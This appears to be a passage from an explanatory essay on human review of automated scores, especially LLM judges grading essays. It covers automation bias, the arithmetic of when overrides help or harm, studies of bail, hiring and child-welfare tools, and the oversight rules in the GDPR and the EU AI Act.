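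In this experiment, 67 of the 150 people chose "medium", 58 chose the right answer, and only 25 endorsed the wrong assessment. Compromise was therefore much more common than blind agreement, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an online essay, cites the experiment as evidence that the usual sequence leads people to agree blindly with a wrong judge. Compromise is also harder to detect, because a teacher who changes a 4 to a 3 appears to have used her own judgment, even if she would have given a 2 without seeing the judge's score.

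### How an accepted error becomes a human label

An error that gets past the teacher can affect more than one student:

1. The judge gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 2.
2. The teacher reviews the essay and leaves the 4.
3. The software stores the essay with the 4 as her grade.
4. The judge later receives it as a graded example, or an engineer uses it for training, and similar essays get a 4 too.
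5. The teacher tests the judge on other essays she has reviewed, and it agrees with her grades.

The last step hides the problem. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share *e* of essays, and the teacher accepts a share *u* of its wrong scores but makes no other mistakes. The judge's agreement with her stored grades is then

measured agreement = (1 − e) + e × u

If the AI judge is wrong on 30 percent of the essays and the reviewer accepts half of those wrong scores, measured agreement between them is 85 percent, although the judge is right only 70 percent of the time. If she accepts every score, agreement is 100 percent.

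The errors that survive review are also disproportionately the ones that people find hard to see. Suppose a scorer misspelled 100 figures and made 100 errors about the rules, and reviewers caught them at the rates that Beck and colleagues found. They would miss 18 of the misspelled figures and 69 of the errors about the rules. A scorer trained on the reviewed cases would then learn mostly errors about the rules.

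Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such errors compound when developers use the labels to train or calibrate a judge. This is plausible, but the experiments by Beck, Schroeder and Agudo and their colleagues covered only one round of review. None retrained a system on the reviewed cases and then had people review it again. The teacher's genuine corrections also enter the record and counteract these errors, so the judge may still improve, but by less than the agreement figure suggests. At a minimum, the software should record whether she had seen the judge's score when she gave each grade. She could then exclude the grades she gave after seeing it from any test.

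### Experts on familiar work

Most participants in these experiments were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for a small payment. A teacher may be harder to mislead, because she knows her subject, has a reason to care about the result, and may have to explain a grade to a parent.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine lists ten. Five of those ten gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with specialist knowledge on work they don't normally do, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found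 no automation bias also tested experts on their own kind of work.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers have little incentive to check recommendations properly. Money alone may not change this, since the bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues had no clear effect. But the bonus was small, and only one worker in ten could win it. Few workers caught the errors that required understanding the rules, so knowledge may matter more than motivation.

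The survey can't separate these explanations, because the experts had both more knowledge and more at stake. Most of the studies that found bias also involved predictions, which are harder to check than judgments about the present. The evidence is also mixed. Agudo and colleagues justified testing ordinary people by citing earlier work in which professionals and laypeople behaved alike when using automated systems in court cases.

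Expertise may also fade when people stop using it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. A teacher who spends years reviewing scores and rarely grades an essay from scratch could lose some of the skill that makes her a good reviewer.

### Grading before seeing the score

Having the teacher enter her grade before the judge's score appears is the most direct remedy for anchoring and the one with the most experimental support. Besides their own results, Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less often, although some still did.

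Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, used the same order for actual essay grading. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones graded 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They then saw an AI system's scores, its confidence and its explanations, and could revise their own grades. The researchers compared everything with the grades that teachers had given the essays in the original exam:

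| Grader | QWK alone | QWK after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.526 | 0.661 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| AI system | 0.730 | – |

The trainees improved significantly. The experienced teachers' gain could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but their revised grades matched the exam grades better than their own first grades or the AI's scores did. The trainees' revised grades were still further from the exam grades than the AI's scores were, so by this measure they would have done better to copy the AI. The exam grades came from people who hadn't seen the AI's scores, unlike the reviewed labels in the study by Schroeder and colleagues, so the comparison isn't circular.

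The experiment doesn't show that grading first caused the improvement, because nobody in the study saw the AI's score first, and rereading an essay might help even without AI. Xiao and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and leave open when unreliable AI feedback might mislead graders.

If the teacher grades all 300 essays before looking at the judge's scores, the judge hasn't saved her any grading. She can instead grade a random 30 first and use only those to steer and test the judge. For each of these essays, she should keep her grades from before and after she sees the judge's score. The later grade may be better for the student if the judge's output helped her notice something she had missed, but only the earlier one is independent of the judge. The graders in Texas who never see the engine's score provide independent grades on a much larger scale.

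Dietz also objects that people who grade before seeing the judge's score get no help. Reducing a long answer to one number is tiring, and even trained experts are inconsistent and overlook details. Hiding the judge's score does not reduce criteria drift either.

### Planted errors and smaller changes

A school could also check its reviewers by planting errors, which means mixing some deliberately wrong scores in with the judge's real ones. The share of these that a teacher catches gives an estimate of how many real errors there were:

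estimated real errors = real errors corrected / share of planted errors caught

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and corrects 30 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 30/0.6, or 50, so she has probably missed about 20.

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose a school plants mixed-up digits, which reviewers catch 82 percent of the time. The judge's real mistakes are about the rules, and reviewers catch those 31 percent of the time. Out of 100 real errors, they would correct 31, and the formula would put the total at 31/0.82, or about 38. The school would think its reviewers had missed 7 errors when they had missed 69.

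Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove them before students see their grades. Beck and colleagues suggest future research on spreading them through a task. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal for "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether staff rely too much on AI. The experiments on wrong suggestions show that planting errors can measure how many errors people miss, but not that people review more carefully when they know some errors are deliberate.

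Beck and colleagues also propose having one person mark the machine's suggestions as right or wrong and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the first person. They didn't test this, and a teacher working alone couldn't do it.

Warning reviewers about AI error takes much less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task with an AI system. A warning reduced how much participants took on the AI's bias, and the researchers found no evidence that this effect depended on whether the AI raised false alarms or missed real cases. It is unclear whether a warning would still help a teacher who has seen it on every essay for a term.

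### People choose what matters, and the model finds it

Dietz proposes that people decide which pieces of information, called nuggets, a good answer should contain, and that a language model check each answer for those nuggets. People would do this instead of reviewing the machine's scores or producing their own. Researchers have evaluated search systems with nuggets for about two decades, but people used to do the matching by hand, which was slow and expensive.

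Her prototype works as follows:

1. An expert reads some answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them. She highlights important passages or makes notes, and classes each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
2. A language model turns her notes into one clear question, which she can edit. It may not add points of its own.
3. The program shows which answers contain the nugget, how fully they cover it on a scale from 1 to 5, and the passages that match. If the wording catches too much or too little, she revises it.
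4. After the model has checked all the answers, the expert looks at the resulting ranking. She can change the weights of the categories or look at the effect of a single nugget.

In Dietz's example, the answers are about demand for avocados. The expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in the Mexican avocado industry, and the model turns it into a question about how rising demand has contributed to crime. Similarly, a teacher grading a history exam might require an explanation of how reparations affected the German economy. She would set this requirement before seeing any score, so no score could anchor her choice. If a student disputed the result, she could check which passage, if any, the model had matched to the requirement.

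The method suits answers that need particular facts or arguments. It is less clear how it would handle organisation or style. Each new exam question also needs its own list, and the expert may miss a point that appears in none of the answers she reads. Anchoring could return in the later steps, when the program shows her what the model has matched. She may accept a poor match for the same reasons that people accept a poor score, or reword the nugget to fit what the model can find.

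Dietz describes a working prototype but reports no study of people using it, so whether it works better than grading first is untested. A fair test would give the people using each method the same time and compare their results with careful grades from people who had used neither. It would also need to include some wrong matches, to see whether experts catch them more often than reviewers catch wrong scores.

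## Overriding a score: when it helps and when it harms

Even if the teacher grades every essay before she sees the AI judge's score, so that it can't sway her first grade, her review can make the final grades worse. An override may correct an error, but it may also replace a right score with a wrong one, and a more accurate AI judge leaves fewer errors for her to correct.

### The condition for review to help

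The result depends on four shares:

- *a*: the share of the scorer's scores that are right
- *d*: the share of the wrong scores that the reviewer notices
- *c*: the share of the wrong scores she notices that she puts right
- *f*: the share of the right scores that she changes to wrong ones

After review, the right scores are those she left alone and those she repaired:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dc

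Take an invented reviewer who notices half of the wrong scores, repairs 80 percent of those and spoils 2 percent of the right scores. The table shows what happens when she reviews 1,000 essays:

| Scorer's accuracy | Wrong scores repaired | Right scores spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |
| 98% | 8 | about 20 | about 96.8% |

The same person improves the first scorer and harms the second. Subtracting *a* from the final accuracy shows that review helps when (1 − a)dc is larger than af, which means

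dc / f > a / (1 − a)

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to fix a wrong score than to make a correct one wrong, which is 20 here. The right side is the number of correct scores for every wrong one, which is 9 for the first scorer and 49 for the second. She fixes as many scores as she makes wrong when the scorer is correct about 95.2 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that each essay has one right score, that all mistakes matter equally and that the reviewer's habits stay the same as the scorer improves. The last assumption is doubtful. A better scorer may leave only the errors that are hardest to see, which would lower *d*, but people may also override it less often, which would lower *f*. The break-even point also moves if some mistakes matter more than others. Reviewing the 98 percent scorer would still be worthwhile if correcting a wrong score did,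 on average, about two and a half times as much good as changing a right one did harm.

The condition also explains why experiments with many planted errors can make review look better than it is. In the test by Beck and colleagues, four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so accepting them all would have produced 43 percent accuracy. The workers reached 66 to 68 percent. If the scorer had been right nine times out of ten, the same workers might have lowered its accuracy.

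### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can improve on a good scorer in two ways. She may have information that the scorer lacks, such as that a student copied a clever analysis from a class handout. Or she may notice that the scorer misused the information it had, for example by crediting the student with a sentence from a quotation.

How easily people recognise errors depends on the task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that people can see when an image classifier has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at predicting which defendants will appear in court. A misread quotation is closer to the image error, because the evidence is on the page.

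Extra information can also mislead the teacher. A student's name may trigger a prejudice, and a bad morning may make her harsher. She may also be too confident and change a score over a slight doubt. Such overrides are harmful when the scorer is good. If she reversed one in ten pass-or-fail verdicts at random, accuracy would drop from 90 to 82 percent, because nine in ten of the verdicts she reversed would have been right.

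### Child-welfare staff and miscalculated scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case where overrides seem to have helped. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that the child would be removed from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

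For more than a year, a software fault fed wrong values into some of the scores. The researchers later recalculated what the tool should have displayed for 11,802 reports and compared this with what staff did. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake.

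Staff hadn't simply ignored the tool. After its introduction, the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

The recalculated score used here as the standard of correctness is only a prediction. Later decisions by social workers offer some support for using it. When they visited families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, they opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15 percent for other families in that range. But nobody visited the families that staff had screened out, so these decisions can't show how many children at risk staff missed.

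The faulty scores were also unusually easy to correct. Staff could use the county's records to look up the right values, which the tool had lost, and they had done the same work before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can make up for faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that they can correct a prediction based on accurate inputs.

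### Hiring managers and bail judges

Overrides have a worse record when the scorer was working normally. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The researchers counted it as an exception when, for instance, a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one.

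Hoffman and colleagues measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed, because turnover was high and the firms paid for weeks of training. The data covered about 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they chose from similar applicants. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that exceptions had raised productivity.

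The researchers couldn't see who had been offered a job, so a manager whose applicants rated green had turned the job down would look like one who had overruled the test. They also compared managers with one another, so some individual exceptions may have been good decisions.

A study of bail decisions comes closer to separating good overrides from bad ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

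The misconduct rate among people the bail judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number. About 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm. The other 90 percent did worse, and nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The two groups had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar in its data. Their accuracy seems to have differed because they used private information differently. In a survey, the more accurate group gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate group gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate group also overreacted to striking cases. After hearing that another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release,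 they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Letting only the best bail judges override the algorithm would require identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much better than they could tell which judges were good, because most of the individual estimates were too imprecise. Training judges, for example in which extra facts predict misconduct, might be more practical.

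Bail judges also respond to pressures that have little to do with accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A recommendation may also make a decision easier to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which only some cases came with a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

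### Measuring accuracy when some outcomes stay hidden

When a bail judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. This means researchers can't measure directly from the records how well the algorithm would have done on its own. Leaving out the detained people would bias the comparison, because judges try to detain those they consider most dangerous.

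Comparing raw misconduct rates would also be unfair because a bail judge who releases 90 percent of defendants will usually see more misconduct than one who releases 70 percent, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each bail judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, starting with the lowest scores.

The study could estimate the algorithm's result because cases reached the bail judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose the algorithm would release everyone in a certain group. One bail judge releases 80 percent of this group, and 16 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90 percent, and 18 percent of those released commit misconduct. If the trend continues, releasing the whole group would give a misconduct rate of 20 percent. The study fitted such trends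 across many bail judges and repeated this for different cut-off scores.

Without this step, one can only assume the extremes, that every detained person would have behaved well or that every one would have committed misconduct. The share of bail judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Results were similar when the researchers changed how they fitted the trend or which kinds of misconduct they counted. The comparison still assumes that bail judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. A judge who released a parent to look after a child might have made a humane decision that the study would count as a prediction error.

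For essays, independent graders have to provide the standard. To find out whether the teacher's overrides helped, they need to mark only the essays whose scores she changed. If she corrected 12 wrong scores and made 5 right ones wrong, 7 more essays have the right score after her review. To estimate how many errors she missed, the graders also need to mark a random sample of the essays whose scores she left alone.

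### Experiments on people with and without algorithms

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden outcomes by using old cases with known outcomes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. Those workers still predicted less accurately than the algorithm, so they lost accuracy by departing from its predictions. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's.

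Seeing the algorithm's predictions also led people to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. An algorithm that passes every fairness test on its own can therefore still contribute to unfair decisions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk about this work and similar experiments on lending, reports that people who saw risk scores also became more averse to risk. They may then detain a defendant they would otherwise have released at the same estimated risk.

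Online workers are a poor substitute for bail judges because they have no private information about the defendants and no professional experience, but the pattern isn't limited to them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. This fits the condition for review, since a person who is better at the task should usually be better at telling which scores are wrong.

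The better of the two is a demanding standard for the combinations to meet, and on average they did beat people working alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved current language models. How much a more capable model would change the result presumably depends on whether people also get better at recognising its remaining errors.

Skilled professionals can have this problem too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which algorithmic predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

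### Sending uncertain cases to a person

If reviewing every score does harm, reviewing only the uncertain ones may help. Suppose the 98 percent scorer flags 100 of its 1,000 scores as uncertain, including 12 of its 20 errors. Its accuracy in the flagged group is 88 percent, which is below the hypothetical reviewer's break-even point. She would correct about 5 of these scores and spoil about 2, raising overall accuracy from 98 to about 98.3 percent, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would lower it to 96.8 percent.

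The gain is small, and it assumes she is as accurate on flagged essays as on others. She may be less accurate, because an essay that is borderline for the scorer may be borderline for her too. The 8 errors outside the flagged group also remain.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) illustrates this last problem with a simulation. A weak image model diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays when it was confident and passed the other images to a stronger model, which stood in for a doctor. The combined system misdiagnosed 158 images, and the stronger model had seen only 2 of them. This count leaves out the images that the stronger model diagnosed correctly, so it doesn't show what share of potential errors was prevented by passing images on.

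The Texas and British university results showed that confidence identifies hard cases for some scorers but is useless for others. Its usefulness can also vary between tasks for the same scorer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, on seven sets of texts with graded scales. For each set, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right verdict would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 percent by chance. The figure was between 57 and 70 percent on six sets. On essays by English learners, it was 49 percent, so sending a teacher the least certain verdicts would have been no better than sending her a random selection.

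### When a second scorer agrees

Another method is to run two scorers and send a person the essays on which they differ. Suppose each scorer gives the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 10 of 100 essays. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on only about one essay, so the person will review about nine of each scorer's ten errors. If both are wrong on the same six essays, the person will review only four of each scorer's errors.

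Three LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes, even though Jev works differently from an LLM judge. The researchers took the 12 wrong verdicts in each set about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all, and compared them with the three judges' verdicts on the same items. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. A school that consulted all three judges would have seen a disagreement on at most 10 of the 84 errors.

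More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8 percent. The original three judges repeated 86.5 percent of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, compared with an expected 47.9 percent.

These "errors" are departures from human labels, some of which are debatable. In the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The models may sometimes have converged on a defensible answer. They also shared errors on items where the raters were unanimous, but few of the most confident errors were on such items.

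Disagreement between scorers is still a reason to review an essay, but agreement is a poor reason to skip the review, particularly when both scorers are confident, because a confidence check and a second scorer then miss the same errors. The study also found that passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single scorer, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. It didn't test human reviewers, who may make different mistakes. Having people grade a random sample, as in Texas, can uncover errors that every scorer shares.

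### Dividing the work by criterion

A school can also route individual criteria instead of whole essays. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared six open language models with teaching assistants on 92 exam answers from a software design course. Students had to draw a class diagram, which shows the parts of a system and how they relate. The rubric had 40 criteria, each worth up to one point.

Average agreement between the models and the teaching assistants was 97.5 percent on whether a required part was present. It fell to 84.7 percent on the connections between parts and 82.7 percent on multiplicities, which specify, for example, that a charging station can have many ports but each port belongs to one station. Agreement was only 55 to 60 percent on three criteria about a part introduced near the end of the exam question.

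The study proposes that a model grade whether parts are present, which accounts for about 40 percent of the rubric, and that teaching assistants concentrate on the criteria where agreement was low. If the assistants graded all the other criteria, they would grade about 2,200 of the 3,680 individual points. The model would grade the other 1,470 or so, and at 97.5 percent agreement it would differ from the assistants on about 37 of them.

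If we treat the assistants' grades as correct, the condition for review supports this division. At 97.5 percent accuracy, a reviewer has to be 39 times as likely to fix a wrong score as to make a right one wrong. At 82.7 percent, about 5 times is enough. Checking only the total score would hide this difference, because errors on individual criteria partly cancel out. A student could get the right total and still receive wrong advice about her connections.

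The proposal has yet to be tried, and model errors may not explain all of the low agreement. The three assistants divided the diagrams among themselves, so the study couldn't measure how often two of them would agree. The models also worked from a text description of each diagram, while the assistants looked at the image. If a student typed a multiplicity as loose text beside a line, an assistant could see where it belonged, but the software couldn't reliably connect the text to the line, so the model might not award the point.

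The AI may also score different criteria poorly on the next exam, so teaching assistants would first need to grade a sample on every criterion, including the ones they plan to hand over to it.

### Reviewers less able than the scorer

The reviewers discussed so far could tell wrong scores from right ones at least some of the time. But a school might ask a teacher to check scores for a mathematical proof she can't follow, or for an essay in a language she reads poorly. If she can't tell which scores are wrong, she will change right and wrong ones at the same rate. Her changes will make pass-or-fail verdicts less accurate whenever the automated scorer is right more than half the time.

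Her own grade may still contain useful information, and an average can use it better than an override does. Suppose her errors have a variance of 1.5 and the scorer's have a variance of 0.5, neither grades too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. Replacing the scorer's grade with hers triples the variance. Giving her grade a weight of 0.25 and the scorer's a weight of 0.75 produces a variance of

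0.25² × 1.5 + 0.75² × 0.5 = 0.375

The average is more accurate than either grade alone, even though she is a much weaker grader. To keep the errors independent, she has to grade before she sees the score. The school also needs some essays with expert grades to estimate the weights.

A reviewer who knows relevant facts but not how much they should count can report the facts and leave the weighing to someone else. A bail judge might record that a defendant has lost his home without deciding how far this raises his risk. Many of the less accurate bail judges might have done better this way, since they gave too much weight to weak signs such as an address in another state.

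A reviewer can also detect some errors that she can't correct. She can check whether a passage the scorer quotes is in the essay, whether the points add up, and whether the scorer gives the same essay the same grade twice. In the formula, *d* may be fairly high while *c* is close to zero. If she guesses a new score, she will often replace one wrong score with another, so she should pass the essay to someone who can grade it. If the school has no such person, it has no independent grades from which to estimate *a*, *c*, *d* or *f*, so it can't tell whether her overrides help.

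## Meaningful oversight in law and in institutions

A school that can't tell whether its overrides help can still truthfully report that a teacher approved every grade. This oversight is nominal because the grades would be much the same without the teacher, even if she has authority to change any score. Her oversight is meaningful if she can recognise a wrong score and do something about it. Many laws and guidelines now require meaningful oversight, but Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that none of the policies he examined defined it.

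### Four conditions and thirty seconds per essay

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition based on what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. An overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
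3. Self-control: she can choose any action open to her and carry it out.
4. Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role requires.

Suppose a school lets a grader change any of the AI judge's scores but gives her only thirty seconds per essay. She has causal power over the grades, because whatever she enters counts. She has no power over the judge itself, but that may not matter much. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can override its output and report problems to the provider.

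A reviewer who has thirty seconds for each essay can't read enough to check its score. At 250 words a minute, she can read 125 words, or about a seventh of a 900-word essay. She can notice a score of 14 on a 10-point scale, but she can't tell whether the student explains the quotations on the third page.

The time limit also weakens the other two conditions. She may decide to read a doubtful essay properly but be unable to follow through, and she will tire as she works through the pile. If the school judges her by how many essays she finishes, she also has a reason to accept scores she doubts. Making her answer for her decisions could help or hurt. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who has to file a report after each override may leave a score alone if she believes she can't explain the change well.

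At thirty seconds each, 300 essays take two and a half hours. In the same time, she could read 30 essays for five minutes each. She would have a reasonable chance of meeting all four conditions for those 30, but the school would have to admit that nobody had checked the other 270.

The definition doesn't specify how much time is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave words such as "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. To choose between thirty seconds and three minutes, the school would have to measure how many wrong scores its graders catch at each speed.

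The definition is more useful for deciding whom to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If so, the grader isn't responsible for errors she had no time to find, even though she approved the grades.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

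If "solely" is read literally, an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each decision without looking at it. Green worries that the rule encourages this. Under some official guidance meant to prevent it, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a perfect reviewer would agree with a 98 percent accurate scorer 98 percent of the time. A reviewer who reversed one verdict in ten at random would look more independent but make the results worse.

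In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with another gap. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The referring German court saw that this could leave her without an explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision didn't have the information needed to explain it, and SCHUFA, which did, said it had decided nothing.

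The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, explains that the CJEU relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Whether a score is a decision therefore depends on how people use it, not on whether the company calls it advice.

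The same reasoning might apply if an exam board bought essay scores from a company and adopted nearly all of them. But the case concerned credit scores, and the word "strongly" leaves unclear how many scores the board would have to change before the decision became its own. The ruling still allows scoring like SCHUFA's if it fits one of the three exceptions, though the German court had serious doubts that Germany's law on credit scoring was compatible with Article 22.

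### What an explanation has to make possible

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The dispute in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

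In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The city authorities in Vienna then refused to enforce the ruling, although the company had given her no further information, so she went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who listed what she would need:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the formula that produced the score
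- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. She could check the arithmetic using the formula and her own values, but she would need the list to check whether the company had treated other people the same way.

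In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on how companies must explain automated credit assessments. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can tell which of their data it used. A company that claims a trade secret must take the claim to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

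By then, more than five years had passed since the first Austrian court found in the customer's favour. Most people wouldn't pursue a phone contract for that long, and a student who needs a grade for a university application can't wait five years.

An LLM judge's score is also harder to explain than a credit score. A credit agency can list its factors and weights, but an LLM judge has no such list, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced the score. The school can still show a student the rubric, the judge's instructions and any graded examples. She could then dispute the standard, or show that her essay meets it, without knowing exactly how the model reached its number.

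### Human oversight in the AI Act

While Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the design of high-risk AI systems. Education is among the areas where systems can count as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the main requirements with the four conditions, following the analysis by Sterz and colleagues, who worked from the text shortly before its adoption:

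| Condition | What the AI Act requires | The grader with thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Can change any score |
| Epistemic access | She can understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output | May understand the judge but hasn't read the essay |
| Self-control | She can stay aware of automation bias and decide not to use the output | Has no time to act on a doubt |
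| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent, though penalties encourage compliance | May care most about finishing |

Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14's list doesn't mention understanding the system's input. For an essay scorer, the input is the essay, which this grader doesn't know well enough. Even if a provider gave her a clear interface, a guide to the judge's weaknesses and a working override button, she would still approve essays she hadn't read.

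Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. But the article only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

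The duty may also fall on the wrong organisation. The provider designs the screen, but the school (the "deployer" in the Act) sets the thirty seconds. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A court might decide that support includes enough time, but the Act doesn't say so. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias occurred often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Even careful graders may disagree about the right score for an essay. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's forthcoming technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

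None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Better wording might not be enough. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that a person be free to depart from the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches can do harm:

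1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual cases.
2. Oversight policies allow this on the condition that a person checks the decisions.
3. The check protects people only if reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones and give proper weight to what the algorithm leaves out.
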